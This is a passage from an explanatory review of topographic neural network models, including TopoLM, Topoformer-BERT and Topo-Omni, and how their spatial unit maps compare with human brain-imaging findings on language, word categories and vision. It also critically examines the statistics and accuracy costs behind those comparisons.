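| *TopoNets* language models | Feed-forward hidden units | Queries, keys, values, attention and feed-forward outputs |

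A model that lacks a cluster for some function on its sheets could still have units with that function elsewhere. For example, TopoLM's maps don't show how its feed-forward hidden units divide up nouns and verbs.

All three approaches also give each layer its own sheet or sheets, so distance is undefined between units in different layers, whereas the cortex is continuous. Rathi and colleagues acknowledge that TopoLM therefore has no coherent tissue across the whole system, and that a simulated electrical current could spread only to the edge of one map. Spread within one map was enough for the monkey experiments of Mehrer and colleagues, which simulated stimulation on a single late-layer sheet, but it would not be enough to model a current that spreads from one language area into the next.

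*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) argues against both separate sheets and training from scratch, which limits how capable a topographic model can be. It starts from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a pretrained model with about 3 billion parameters, by a rough count more than twenty times as many as TopoLM has.

Fitting a map to a pretrained transformer brings back the problem of the shared order, because every layer already depends on the order of the residual stream. The researchers insert a trainable square matrix after each layer to convert its activations into units on the sheet, and the matrix's pseudo-inverse converts them back before the next layer. Each matrix starts close to the identity matrix, which changes nothing, so the model initially behaves almost as it did before. During training, the spatial loss can then rearrange and mix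 the units on the sheet while the stream keeps its original order.

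## What the maps in language models contain

Researchers mostly study how a language model's sheets are organised by repeating brain-imaging experiments on the model. They give it the words or sentences that volunteers heard or read in a scanner, compute each unit's selectivity and look for clusters. They have mapped three text-only designs this way: TopoLM, Topoformer-BERT and the GPT-Neo model in *TopoNets*. None was trained on brain recordings, so any resemblance to the human language system has to come from the text, the architecture and the rule that favours similar neighbours.

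### The language network

The human language network is a group of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond more strongly to language than to other input. Its location differs from person to person, so researchers find it in each volunteer with a localizer, a test that compares responses to sentences with responses to strings of non-words. Rathi and colleagues applied the same localizer to TopoLM, using 160 sentences and 160 strings of non-words. The units that responded significantly more to sentences formed several separate clusters across the model's sheets, like the patches of cortex in the human network.

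In people, a given kind of stimulus affects all these patches in much the same way. To compare the model's clusters, the researchers used new stimuli that separate the meaning of words from the structure of sentences, such as "Jabberwocky" sentences, which keep their grammar but have made-up content words.

| Stimuli | Real content words | Sentence structure | Human network | TopoLM's clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
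| Sentences | Yes | Yes | Highest response | High response |
| Unconnected words | Yes | No | Intermediate | No lower than for sentences |
| Jabberwocky sentences | No | Yes | Intermediate | Lower than for sentences |
| Unconnected non-words | No | No | Lowest response | Lower than for sentences |

Most of TopoLM's clusters had similar response profiles, as the human areas do. But TopoLM responds to a list of unconnected words at least as strongly as to a sentence, while the human network responds more strongly to the sentence. The non-topographic baseline doesn't reproduce the human ranking either, so Rathi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the underlying transformer rather than the spatial loss.

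The model's ranking is what one would expect from units that detect real words, whether or not the words form a sentence. The localizer can't distinguish these units from ones that respond to sentence structure, because sentences differ from non-word strings in both words and structure. The model also has no token for a made-up word and represents it as several fragments, so a string of twelve non-words usually contains more tokens, and rarer ones, than a twelve-word sentence. Some of the clusters may respond to this difference in tokens.

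The similarity between clusters is also weaker evidence than it seems. The localizer picked the units in every cluster because they respond more to sentences than to non-words, so the clusters' profiles were likely to share that difference. Only the two intermediate conditions left much room for the clusters to differ. Response is measured as the average absolute activation of a cluster's units, which complicates the comparison. A unit whose activation rises from −3 for non-words to −1 for sentences prefers sentences by its *t*-statistic, but its absolute activation falls.

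*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) describes the shared human profile in much finer detail. It modelled voxel activity in five left-hemisphere language areas using features from a language model, and selected 828 different features at least once. Features chosen for voxels in one area also helped to predict voxels in the others, with a predictivity of 0.50 between areas. The study concludes that one dominant set of features serves the whole network, although the mix of sensitivity to content and to processing difficulty varied between areas. Comparing TopoLM's clusters with human areas at this level of detail would be a far harder test than comparing them over four kinds of stimulus.

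### Verbs and nouns

The second experiment tests for a finer division within language. Its human data come from *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (Hauptman, Elli and colleagues, 2024), a brain-imaging study of 22 sighted and 21 congenitally blind adults. All wore blindfolds, listened to pairs of words and rated how similar the two were in meaning. The nouns named birds, mammals, man-made places and natural places, such as "the crow" and "the swamp". The verbs described giving off light, making a sound, hand actions and mouth actions, such as "to sparkle" and "to bite". Each of the eight categories had 18 words, which gave 288 pairs of nouns and 288 of verbs.

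Nouns produced more activity than verbs in several parietal and temporal areas, including the precuneus, on the inner surface of the parietal lobe. Verbs produced more activity in the left middle temporal gyrus and the left inferior frontal gyrus. Rathi and colleagues reanalysed data from the 22 sighted listeners and measured how strongly the map of verb and noun preferences clustered across the left hemisphere. They then gave the same words to TopoLM and its baseline.

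The next table lists the resulting values of Moran's *I*. The last column gives a rough estimate of the score that pure noise would get after the same amount of blurring. The estimate for the human map assumes that points on the cortical surface are about 2 mm apart and that the data include the 6 mm smoothing described by Hauptman and colleagues.

| Map | Moran's *I* | Pure noise, equally blurred |
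|---|---|---|
| TopoLM, single units | 0.48 | 0 |
| Baseline, single units | 0.11 | 0 |
| TopoLM, with simulated scanner blur | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Baseline, with simulated scanner blur | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Human cortex | 0.96 | about 0.86 |

After blurring, TopoLM scores 0.81, which is 84% of the human score of 0.96. A completely random layout reaches 63% of the human score after the same blurring. Most of the model's blurred score, and probably most of the human score, therefore comes from the blur.

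A fairer comparison measures how far each map's score rises from its own noise level towards a perfect score of 1. TopoLM covers about half of that distance, with or without the blur, and the human map covers about 70%. The human figure is uncertain because a small error in the assumed spacing changes it noticeably, and because averaging 22 brains and projecting the scanner's 2.5 mm voxels onto the cortical surface add further smoothing. The human map's larger number of points also raises its score.

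This is no reason to doubt the human noun and verb areas, which Hauptman and colleagues tested against random relabellings of their data. But it does mean that we can learn little from the match between 0.81 and 0.96 about how brain-like the model's map is. The useful evidence is the comparison of single units, 0.48 against 0.11, which shows that the spatial loss clusters units with similar noun or verb preferences.

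The baseline's 0.11 suggests slightly more order than chance would produce, since a random layout on a sheet of 784 units should usually score within about 0.02 of zero. Rathi and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it is too small to change the comparison.

Another possible flaw was that every noun in the experiment came with "the" and every verb with "to", so the model could have separated the two classes by these words alone. When the researchers removed "the" and "to", the clusters became clearer. The meanings or typical uses of the nouns and verbs themselves must therefore account for much of the map.

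### Concrete and abstract words

A map of nouns and verbs could reflect either meaning or grammar. Moseley and Pulvermüller (2014), in *Nouns, verbs, objects, actions, and abstractions*, designed an experiment to pull them apart. While in the scanner, 18 English speakers silently read 160 words, 40 of each of these kinds:

- concrete nouns, such as "mouse" and "cheese";
- concrete verbs, such as "peel" and "chomp";
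- abstract nouns, such as "clue" and "truce";
- abstract verbs, such as "faze" and "bide".

Each word appeared for 150 milliseconds, mixed with 200 filler words and rows of hash marks. Words in the four groups had similar lengths and frequencies. If the brain organises words by grammar, nouns and verbs should produce different activity whether they are concrete or abstract. If it organises them by meaning, the difference should appear only for concrete words, which have clear links to objects and actions.

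Nouns and verbs produced different brain activity only when they were concrete. Concrete verbs activated motor and premotor cortex, which plan and carry out movements, more strongly than concrete nouns did, while concrete nouns activated inferior frontal areas more strongly. Moseley and Pulvermüller conclude that the brain's response depends on a word's meaning, not its class.

TopoLM has a similar pattern. Without blurring, its map of verb against noun preferences had a Moran's *I* of 0.80 for concrete words and 0.23 for abstract ones (*p* < 0.001). The baseline's scores of 0.11 and 0.12 did not differ reliably. The human scans were not available for this study, so Rathi and colleagues could compare the model's maps with them only qualitatively.

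A spatial loss can produce clusters even for a meaningless contrast, but if that fully explained the scores, abstract words should have scored about as high as concrete ones. The 0.23 for abstract words roughly indicates how much clustering the loss produces when the two classes barely differ, and both 0.48 and 0.80 are well above it. The estimate is rough because a single pair of word lists can score high or low by luck. A proper comparison would assign the words to two groups at random many times and compute *I* each time.

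The baseline is almost uninformative here because its units have no meaningful layout. It would score close to zero for both concrete and abstract words even if it distinguished concrete nouns from verbs perfectly. A better control would count the baseline units with a significant preference in each case. If there were many more such units for concrete words than for abstract words, the difference would come from ordinary language modelling, and the spatial loss would only make it visible on a sheet.

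Another, simpler possibility is that some of the clusters reflect spelling instead of meaning. The four word groups matched in length and frequency, but concrete nouns and concrete verbs may have differed in how many tokens the model splits them into. Repeating the test with single-token words would show whether this explains any of the clusters.

Moseley and Pulvermüller explain their human finding by "grounded" meaning, in which the brain circuit for "peel" includes parts of the motor system because people learn the word together with the action. TopoLM was trained only on text, so its clusters show that the way people use words in writing can be enough to separate concrete nouns from concrete verbs. This doesn't contradict the grounded account, which also explains why the difference in humans appears in motor cortex. TopoLM has no motor cortex, so it can't reproduce that part of the finding.

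### Clusters without selective units

Rathi and colleagues gave the same words to Topoformer-BERT, which gets its maps from local connections inside the attention blocks. All scores in this table are for single units, without blurring.

| Contrast | TopoLM, Moran's *I* | Topoformer-BERT, Moran's *I* | Topoformer-BERT, significant units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs against nouns, words from the listening study | 0.48 | 0.66 | 10.6% |
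| Concrete verbs against concrete nouns | 0.80 | 0.60 | None |
| Abstract verbs against abstract nouns | 0.23 | 0.61 | None |

Topoformer-BERT clusters nouns and verbs about as well as TopoLM does when judged by Moran's *I* alone. But almost none of its units have a statistically significant preference for nouns or verbs, and its scores are the same for concrete and abstract words. A smooth sheet with no noun–verb preference would be expected to produce these scores, and Topoformer's starting weights alone could make its sheets that smooth. Rathi and colleagues therefore conclude that its clusters don't match the organisation of the brain.

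To support this conclusion, they recomputed Moran's *I* within "islands" of significant units for the words from the listening study. TopoLM scored 0.52, almost the same as the 0.53 for its whole maps in this comparison. Topoformer-BERT scored −0.51, which they interpret as dispersion, meaning that neighbours differ more than chance would predict.

That interpretation is doubtful, because the formula forces very small islands to have negative scores. If an island has *N* units that are all neighbours of one another, and the calculation subtracts the island's own average, then

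$$I = -\frac{1}{N-1},$$

whatever the units' values. Two adjacent units always score −1, three mutual neighbours −0.5, and a 2 × 2 block −0.33. A score of −0.51 is thus what islands of about three units would produce, even if their preferences were nearly identical. The calculation does confirm that Topoformer-BERT's significant units are scattered in tiny groups, but not that neighbours within these groups respond differently.

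Rathi and colleagues point out that the comparison between Topoformer-BERT and TopoLM is also not controlled. Topoformer-BERT was trained on much less text, and its design and training task differ from TopoLM's. Its poor results on nouns and verbs therefore don't prove that local connections are worse than a smoothness loss.

### Meaning and grammar in Topoformer's maps

Binhuraib and colleagues tested Topoformer-BERT on eight sets of 76 sentences that they wrote or borrowed. The two halves of each set differ in one property. In the keys of the last layer, they computed which half each unit responded to more strongly, and by how much.

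In four of the sets, the sentences varied freely. One set compared intact sentences with scrambled ones, and the others compared sentences about animate and inanimate things, concrete and abstract topics, and visual and motor content. All four produced strong, smooth maps, each with a different pattern. The remaining sets used minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in a single word. One tested whether a sentence made sense, and the other three tested grammar: subject-verb agreement, the use of words such as "himself", and sentences that mislead the reader about their structure. These maps were weak and were visible only on a colour scale five times as sensitive.

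This difference doesn't show that the model organises meaning and ignores grammar. A minimal pair changes one word, so the average activation over the sentence hardly changes, and any map based on that average will be faint. Scrambling a sentence or changing its topic changes that average much more. A fair test would need a grammatical contrast that changes the activations as much as a change of topic does.

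The researchers also trained a classifier to tell the two halves of each set apart from the activations in the same layer. It did well on the sets with free variation and poorly on the minimal pairs. On the set with words such as "himself", it was right only 18% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Binhuraib and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The training sentences probably included the partners of some test sentences. Partners produce almost the same activations but carry opposite labels, so the classifier would learn to give the wrong answer. An ordinary BERT gave similar classification results overall, which suggests that both models contain the same information and Topoformer only arranges it differently on a grid.

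Even in the strong maps, animate and inanimate content produced nearly the same average pattern of activity over the grid, rather than activating separate places. The selectivity came from small deviations from that pattern. The same was true of the ordinary BERT and of a third, publicly available model. A coloured map of *t*-statistics can therefore make a small difference look large.

The next step was a comparison with brains. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in a scanner. Within each person's language network, responses became less correlated with distance, more steeply than in shuffled data, so there is some spatial order even inside this fairly uniform system. To match it with the model, the researchers used a form of partial least squares. Let **X** hold the response of every voxel to every sentence, and **Y** the activation of every model unit to the same sentences.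 The method decomposes the table of covariances between them:

$$\mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{Y} = \mathbf{U}\,\mathbf{\Sigma}\,\mathbf{V}^{\top}$$

Each column of **U** is a set of weights over voxels, and the matching column of **V** is a set of weights over units. Together they define one component, a weighted sum of voxels and a weighted sum of units chosen to vary together as closely as possible. The researchers fitted the components to 80% of the sentences and checked whether the two sums still varied together on the remaining 20%.

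The first two components were generally reliable in every part of the attention block, and later ones were reliable less often. The agreement was stronger than with brain areas outside the language network and stronger than with an untrained Topoformer. However, an ordinary BERT aligned with the brain just as well, which was possible because a weighted sum doesn't depend on where the units are. The experiment shows that Topoformer and the language network respond to some of the same properties of sentences, but it provides no evidence that their layouts agree. The layout does allow a component's weights to be drawn as a map, and they form smooth patches on Topoformer's grid as well as on the cortex. Binhuraib and colleagues acknowledge that the properties behind these patches are hard to interpret in both.

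### How far back in the text a unit responds

*TopoNets* examines each unit's integration window, the stretch of preceding text that affects it. Some units respond only to the last few words, while others are still affected by words from much earlier. Earlier studies with brain scanners and implanted electrodes found similar differences between groups of neurons in the human language system.

To measure a window, the researchers swapped words in the input and recorded how much each unit's response changed as the swapped word lay further back. They then fitted the change at a distance of Δ words with a mixture of two curves:

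$$\theta(\Delta) \approx c\,(\Delta + 1)^{-a} + (1 - c)\,e^{-b\Delta}$$

The number *c* sets the share of each curve, *a* sets how fast the power law declines, and *b* does the same for the exponential. Both curves start at 1, but the power law has a much longer tail, as an example with *a* and *b* both equal to 1 shows:

| Distance of the swapped word | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
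| 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 19 | 0.05 | almost 0 |

In the topographic GPT-Neo, exponential windows were most common in early layers and power-law windows in the middle layers, as in earlier results on ordinary language models. On the sheets, units with exponential windows formed clusters, and so did units with power-law windows. A third type of cluster contained units that neither curve described well. *TopoNets* does not explain this third type. These units may have windows that follow sentence boundaries instead of a fixed number of words, since the paper also maps a "sentence-yoked" coefficient next to the other two.

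The clusters are expected. A feed-forward block processes each token separately, so its units can only inherit their windows from their inputs. TopoLoss makes neighbouring units weight these inputs similarly, and units with similar input weights usually have similar windows. The mixture of window types within a layer is more informative, because the loss does not require it.

The comparison with people is also at an early stage. *TopoNets* shows the clusters as coloured maps, without a score that could be compared with brain data, and calls for further work on how they correspond to the human language system. It isn't clear at what scale the brain separates these windows. A 2020 study by Blank and Fedorenko found no evidence that whole language regions differ in their windows, so the differences measured with implanted electrodes may be between small groups of neurons within a region.

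### Missing anatomy and untried contrasts

Positions on these maps do not correspond to places in the brain. Human noun and verb areas lie in named regions, such as the precuneus or the middle temporal gyrus, while a cluster on one of TopoLM's 24 sheets has only a row and a column in an arbitrary layout. Researchers can compare how strongly the clusters separate and how they respond, but not whether nouns lie in front of verbs or which areas adjoin each other. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* reports the same limit for a later model, whose sheet does not reproduce the relative positions of human areas.

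The models were not trained on brain data, but Rathi and colleagues chose TopoLM's spatial weight partly by how much topography it produced. If they judged topography by the noun and verb maps, those maps are partly a result of that choice.

Researchers have so far compared few contrasts between these models and the human brain, although existing data would allow more. The listening study contains eight categories of words, which TopoLM's analysis merged into two. Hauptman and colleagues found that nouns for animals activate an upper part of the precuneus more than nouns for places do, in both sighted and congenitally blind people. This suggests that the specialisation does not require vision, so a model that learns only from text might develop it too. Topoformer's maps for animate and inanimate sentences support this possibility, but nobody appears to have tested whether animals and places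 occupy separate clusters in TopoLM.

As of December 2026, no other laboratory appears to have repeated the TopoLM experiments. The closest thing to a replication is the same group's 2026 multimodal model, in which the sentence localizer again picked out a strongly selective set of units.

In EPFL's *A new AI language model that mimics the organization of the brain* (2025), Martin Schrimpf, the head of that group, said that TopoLM contains clusters nobody has yet looked for in human brains. He announced an imaging study with colleagues in the United States to search for them. The human findings that TopoLM has matched so far were all public before the model was, so this study would test it on results its designers could not have known.

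## One sheet for vision, hearing and language

The cortex is one continuous surface, so neighbouring areas share borders. V1 lies next to V2, for example, and neurons on either side of their border respond to the same part of the image. Models with a separate sheet for each layer can't show which areas are next to each other, or whether a patch continues from one stage of processing into the next.

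In June 2026 researchers at the EPFL laboratory that built TopoLM released Topo-Omni, a model with all its layers on one sheet. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* describes it. Topo-Omni is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which takes in video, sound and text.

### Joining a hundred layers

Qwen2.5-Omni-3B has three parts. A vision encoder with 32 layers processes video frames, and an audio encoder with 32 layers processes sound. A language module with 36 layers combines their outputs with any text and writes the answer. The sheet takes shape in five steps:

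1. After each layer, a trainable square matrix turns a token's numbers into units on the sheet, and its pseudo-inverse turns them back.
2. The computer arranges each layer's units in a rectangle and joins the rectangles in layer order, which gives one long sheet for each part of the model.
3. It places the vision and audio sheets side by side and the language sheet on top of them.
4. It averages each unit's activations over two-second windows.
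5. It picks neighbourhoods at random places on the combined sheet, computes the correlation loss in each and averages the results.

A neighbourhood can cross the border between two layers, or between vision and hearing, so the loss can pull related units together across it. But the researchers chose which parts of the model lie side by side, so training did not place vision next to hearing. They leave a systematic study of the borders to future work. They compare Topo-Omni only with models that have no spatial loss. A version with the same loss on separate sheets would show which results need a shared sheet.

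Joining the layers may also bring back the copied pattern that Rathi and colleagues avoided in TopoLM by shuffling each sheet's layout and smoothing each block's own output. Topo-Omni's units represent the full residual stream, and its published design doesn't include shuffling. A face cluster in one layer could therefore reappear at the same place in the next layers, producing a row of copies on the joined sheet.

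### Training data and settings

The training set was small, with 4,364 videos from the Koala-36M collection. The unmodified Qwen model captioned each video, and Topo-Omni was trained to reproduce those captions, a method called self-distillation. The task loss therefore keeps the model close to its original behaviour while the spatial loss organises the sheet.

TopoLM weights its spatial loss three times as heavily as Topo-Omni, although its coefficient is smaller (2.5 against 20). TopoLM adds up the losses of 24 sheets, so its weight on the average sheet is 24 × 2.5 = 60, whereas Topo-Omni averages over neighbourhoods.

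Each training step uses 100 neighbourhoods, about one per layer, compared with five per sheet in TopoLM. The paper does not state their radius, which determines how much difference sharing a sheet makes. With TopoLM's radius of 5, only neighbourhoods centred within five grid steps of a border would contain units from both sides.

### Patches for sights, sounds and thought

To find clusters, the researchers used a localizer that Marvi and colleagues designed for brain scanners. Volunteers watch videos of faces, bodies, scenes, objects or words while listening to one of five kinds of sound, such as stories or arithmetic problems. Data from six volunteers were public. The next table gives the strength of each preference as d′. Its last column compares the model region's responses to all ten conditions with those of the human region.

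| Contrast | Human counterpart | d′ in Topo-Omni | Correlation with human responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces against objects | Fusiform face area | 0.36 | 0.88 (*p* = 0.012) |
| Objects against words | Lateral occipital complex | 0.14 | 0.89 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Scenes against objects | Parahippocampal place area | 0.21 | 0.63 (*p* = 0.077) |
| Words against objects | Visual word form area | 0.19 | 0.61 (*p* = 0.063) |
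| Bodies against objects | Extrastriate body area | 0.21 | 0.38 (*p* = 0.29) |
| Sentences against non-words | Language network | 1.39 | Not reported |
| Arithmetic against stories | Multiple demand network, active in many difficult tasks | 0.54 | Not reported |
| False beliefs against outdated photographs | Theory of mind network, used to reason about other minds | 0.15 | Not reported |

Most of the visual preferences are weak. The paper's significance tests overstate their strength by treating hundreds of units in a cluster as independent observations, although the loss trained those units to respond alike. Choosing the units by their preference also builds in part of the agreement, as it does for TopoLM's language clusters, but the match for bodies is still poor.

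The audio encoder has a region that responds less to "quilted" speech than to the other conditions. Quilting keeps the basic acoustic properties of speech but destroys its structure. The region's responses correlate at 0.69 with those of the human superior temporal gyrus. The paper reports that another region prefers human voices, but it describes the contrast in two ways. The main text compares speech with laughs, sighs and coughs, while the appendix compares voices, including laughs and coughs, with environmental sounds and music. The region could therefore prefer speech or voices in general.

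Visual contrasts produce almost no selectivity in the audio encoder, and the speech contrast produces none in the vision encoder. The architecture guarantees this separation because the audio encoder receives no pictures and the vision encoder receives no sound, though the researchers compare it with the division between senses in the brain.

The researchers also tested for finer maps:

- For retinotopy, they showed the model rotating wedges and shrinking rings and recorded which position each unit preferred. Part of the sheet had smooth maps of direction and of distance from the centre of gaze. It had no clear pinwheels, and the preferred distance did not increase from one stage to the next.
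- For tonotopy, the orderly arrangement of preferred sound frequencies in auditory cortex, they played pure tones from 100 to 7,000 hertz. Neighbouring units in the audio encoder tended to prefer similar frequencies, but the sheet lacked the single gradient from low to high that runs along a landmark in human auditory cortex.

The retinotopic map in Topo-Omni is more surprising than the one in a convolutional network. A vision transformer applies the same weights to every image patch, and Topo-Omni averages a unit's activations over all the tokens in a time window. A unit can therefore prefer a location only if its responses depend on where a patch lies, probably through the position codes that the transformer adds to its input. Some of the map's smoothness comes from blurring, which the researchers applied to the activations before drawing it.

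### Clustering against the baseline

The non-topographic baseline is the same Qwen model, fine-tuned on the same captions without the spatial loss. Clustering, measured with Moran's *I* inside islands of significant units, was higher in Topo-Omni for every contrast, by a wide margin for visual and auditory ones and by much less for language, arithmetic and theory of mind. The two models had similar numbers of selective units, with preferences of similar strength.

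For the voice contrast, the researchers compared both models with a human map averaged over 218 people. Topo-Omni's islands did not differ significantly from the brain's (*p* = 0.85), while the baseline's were much less clustered (*p* < 0.001). The tests' degrees of freedom imply that Topo-Omni's voice units form 79 islands and the baseline's form 418.

The 4 mm blur applied before computing these scores is wider than TopoLM's, and it would give pure noise on a large sheet a score of about 0.88. A score near the brain's is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the difference between the two models is better evidence.

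The researchers attribute the smaller margin for higher cognition to the type of input, because they ran these tests with text and the model's sheet had learned from video and sound. Weak selectivity might explain the result for theory of mind, where no unit passed the usual threshold of *p* < 0.001 and the researchers had to relax it to 0.05, but it can't explain the result for language, which has the strongest selectivity of all. Playing the same sentences as speech would test the researchers' explanation directly.

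### Driving and suppressing face units

The researchers then changed the activity of selective units to see whether the model's answers depended on them. For each category *c*, they subtracted the units' average activations for all other categories from their average for *c*. They added a multiple λ of this difference to the chosen units while the model processed a new input:

$$\mathbf{a} \leftarrow \mathbf{a} + \lambda\,(\bar{\mathbf{a}}_{c} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{other}})$$

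A positive λ drives the units towards the category, and a negative λ suppresses it. Driving 15% of the face-selective units made the model report a face for nearly every stimulus. Driving body, scene or object units had similar but much weaker effects. Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in the vision encoder reduced face identification to almost zero but left identification of bodies, scenes and objects largely intact. Suppressing units for the other categories barely affected face identification.

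So the face units do influence the model's answers. The experiment doesn't show that their arrangement matters, because the procedure never uses the distance between units, unlike the simulated current in the monkey experiments of Mehrer and colleagues. It chooses units by selectivity and changes them in the direction that separates faces from everything else. The same procedure would work on the baseline, though the researchers did not try it there, and they note that earlier work had already disabled selective units in ordinary models.

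*Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* makes this missing comparison in small vision transformers trained with and without a penalty on differences between neighbouring weights. For each object class, the experiment copied the activations of the 16 most active units from a picture of that class into the processing of another picture and measured how much the output changed. Without the penalty, the change was 1.68 times as large as for 16 random units, and with the strongest penalty it was 2.79 times as large.

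Smoothing therefore seems to make the most active units more influential, although those units hardly formed a patch. They were on average 9.9 grid steps apart, compared with 10.6 without the penalty. The evidence is also weaker than it appears from the paper's headline figures, because there were three networks per setting, and a test on the three networks' averages gave *p* = 0.08.

### Animals and landscapes

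The Topo-Omni researchers also used the model to look for kinds of selectivity that nobody had described in the brain. They worked with recordings of 83 people who watched 49 short videos in a scanner:

1. They cut the videos into two-second segments and used a separate model, Omni-Embed-Nemotron-3B, to represent each segment's meaning as a list of numbers.
2. An algorithm arranged the segments in a tree, with similar segments on nearby branches.
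3. Working down from the top, it split a branch only if at least one of the two new groups produced stronger selectivity on Topo-Omni's sheet. The score was the median *t*-value over all units, comparing the group with everything else.
4. For each final group, the researchers compared people's brain activity during its segments with their activity during the other groups' segments.

One group, mostly interview-like shots of faces, activated the front of the inferior temporal cortex. The researchers treat this result as a check on the method, although the activity was not exactly in the classical face area. Two other groups, one of animals and one of natural landscapes, activated prefrontal cortex, mostly on the right side. The researchers present these two activation patterns as new networks that the model predicted and the human data confirmed.

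However, all 135 animal segments came from one nature documentary, and all 105 landscape segments came from one video about mountain biking. Each comparison is therefore between one film and the rest, and the films also differ in music, pace, narration and how exciting they are, any of which could change prefrontal activity. The effect held across 83 viewers, but this doesn't show that it would hold for other films about animals. The researchers acknowledge that the finding rests on one dataset and call for new stimuli and new volunteers.

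The spatial loss also contributes little to the discovery. Another model supplies the groups. The median *t*-value does not change if the units swap positions, and it favours segments that raise activity across most of the sheet over those that activate a compact patch. The researchers say that a non-topographic version of the model could do the same job. The sheet does not predict where in the brain a network should lie, so the prefrontal location came only from the human data.

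### Similar responses in a new layout

The spatial loss hardly changed how well Topo-Omni's responses match the brain's. Across six regions, the average rank correlation between the model's and the human ten-condition response profiles was 0.51 for Topo-Omni and 0.49 for the baseline. Topo-Omni did better for faces, places and objects, and the baseline did better for words, bodies and speech. When predicting responses to photographs in twelve visual regions, the two models differed significantly in only one, where the baseline was better by 0.004.

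*The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven ordinary models that process video, sound and text together all respond in brain-like ways, consistently across participants. Predictions from these models' internal activity ranked first on unfamiliar material in Algonauts 2025, a public competition to predict brain responses to films. The contribution of Topo-Omni's spatial loss is therefore the layout, which lets researchers draw the selective units as patches and target a patch by its position.

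### New units or a new projection

The layout itself could have come about in two very different ways. The fine-tuning could have changed what the network's own units compute, or it could have changed only the matrices that place them on the sheet. Let **h** be the numbers that a layer outputs for one token, and let *W* be that layer's matrix, so that the units on the sheet are **a** = *W***h**. If *W* is invertible, its pseudo-inverse is the ordinary inverse, and the next layer receives

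$$W^{+}\mathbf{a} = W^{-1}W\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{h}.$$

The network's output is then the same for any invertible *W*, so the spatial loss can reshape *W* without affecting the task loss.

Suppose two neighbouring numbers in **h** are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and *W* sets each of the two matching units on the sheet to its own number plus half of the other. The two units then have a correlation of 0.8. The inverse matrix recovers the original numbers exactly, so the sheet has become smooth without any change to the network.

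The same trick works for a whole layer. If *C* is the covariance matrix of the layer's numbers over the training clips, and *K* is any possible table of correlations that falls with distance on the sheet, then the matrix

$$W = K^{1/2}C^{-1/2}$$

gives units whose covariance is *WCW*<sup>⊤</sup> = *K*. This requires only that *C* is invertible. A projection alone could therefore bring the spatial loss within each layer close to zero, whatever the network had learned. The entries of *W* wouldn't have to move far from their starting values either. In a layer of 1,000 units, changes of 0.03 in every entry of a row add up to a vector about as long as the single 1 that the row starts with.

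Fine-tuning can also change the network's weights, so both processes may have contributed. But the task loss resists changes to the network and not to the matrices, so the spatial loss is easier to reduce by changing the matrices. The nearly unchanged responses fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. If it is right, Topo-Omni is more like the sheet that Doshi and Konkle fitted to a finished AlexNet than like TopoLM, where the spatial loss had to shape the network's own outputs. The patches would still be useful for interventions, because changing units on the sheet affects the next layer, but they would be weak evidence that a pressure for smoothness reorganises what a network learns.

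The paper does not report how much the matrices changed during training, and its baseline uses the identity matrix in their place. Replacing the trained matrices with the identity and measuring the clusters again would show how much of the map lies in the network itself. Training only the matrices, with the pretrained network frozen, would show whether the network needed to change. The code and trained model are public, so other researchers could run the first test without new training.

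## What the penalty costs and how it changes a network

In Topo-Omni, trainable matrices connect the network to the sheet, so the spatial loss can fall while the network's own responses stay almost the same. Most topographic models have no such matrices, so their units have to become more alike, which usually lowers accuracy somewhat. This similarity also makes the responses more redundant, and several groups have tested whether the redundancy makes a network easier to compress, harder to disturb or easier to understand.

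### Accuracy at recognising images

The drop in accuracy seems to depend partly on how much of the network the spatial loss covers. Margalit and colleagues applied it to eight layers, then trained a linear classifier to name the object in each picture from the trained network's output. All five networks with the spatial loss scored lower than all five without it. Truong and Hasson smoothed only one layer, near the output of a network that had already learned to recognise objects, and found almost no drop.

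| Network | Where the spatial loss applies | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 of Margalit and colleagues, 1,000 classes | Eight convolutional layers | 48.5% | 43.9% |
| Small vision transformer, 100 classes | One weight matrix in each of twelve blocks | 61.2% | 59.6% |
| ResNet34 of Truong and Hasson, 100 classes, response loss | One layer near the output | 89.2% | 88.9–89.0% |
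| The same ResNet34, weight loss | One layer near the output | 89.2% | 89.3% |

The rows differ in task and training, so only the gap within each row is informative. ResNet34 had an advantage because its pretraining already covered the 100 classes. Networks with a spatial loss also needed more training to reach the same accuracy. They performed best on held-out pictures after 34 to 43 passes through the data, compared with about 28 for networks without one. In small networks trained from scratch, weak smoothing slightly raised accuracy on handwritten digits, while strong smoothing lowered accuracy on small photographs by up to 2%.

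*TopoNets* compares its penalty, TopoLoss, with older methods. When applied at the same eight places in a ResNet-18, TopoLoss reduced performance by 3%, and the loss of Margalit and colleagues reduced it by 6%. At the strongest setting, TopoLoss reduced performance by 25%, compared with 41% for the network of Qian and colleagues, which averages neighbouring channels.

The figures for the older models don't match the original papers. Margalit and colleagues' medians differ by 4.6 points, or 9.5% of the baseline's accuracy. Qian and colleagues reported a fall of 17 points, or 24%. TopoLoss may still lose the least accuracy, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The networks also learned different tasks, since Margalit and colleagues trained without labels. A fair test would train all the methods on one task and compare their accuracy at equal smoothness.

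A larger network can make up for the lost accuracy. A ResNet-50 with a weak TopoLoss was about as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-18, which has roughly half as many weights. Shah (2025) reports in *Topographic Vision Transformers* that a topographic vision transformer categorised objects with high accuracy and had shorter wiring between and within layers.

### Scores of the language models

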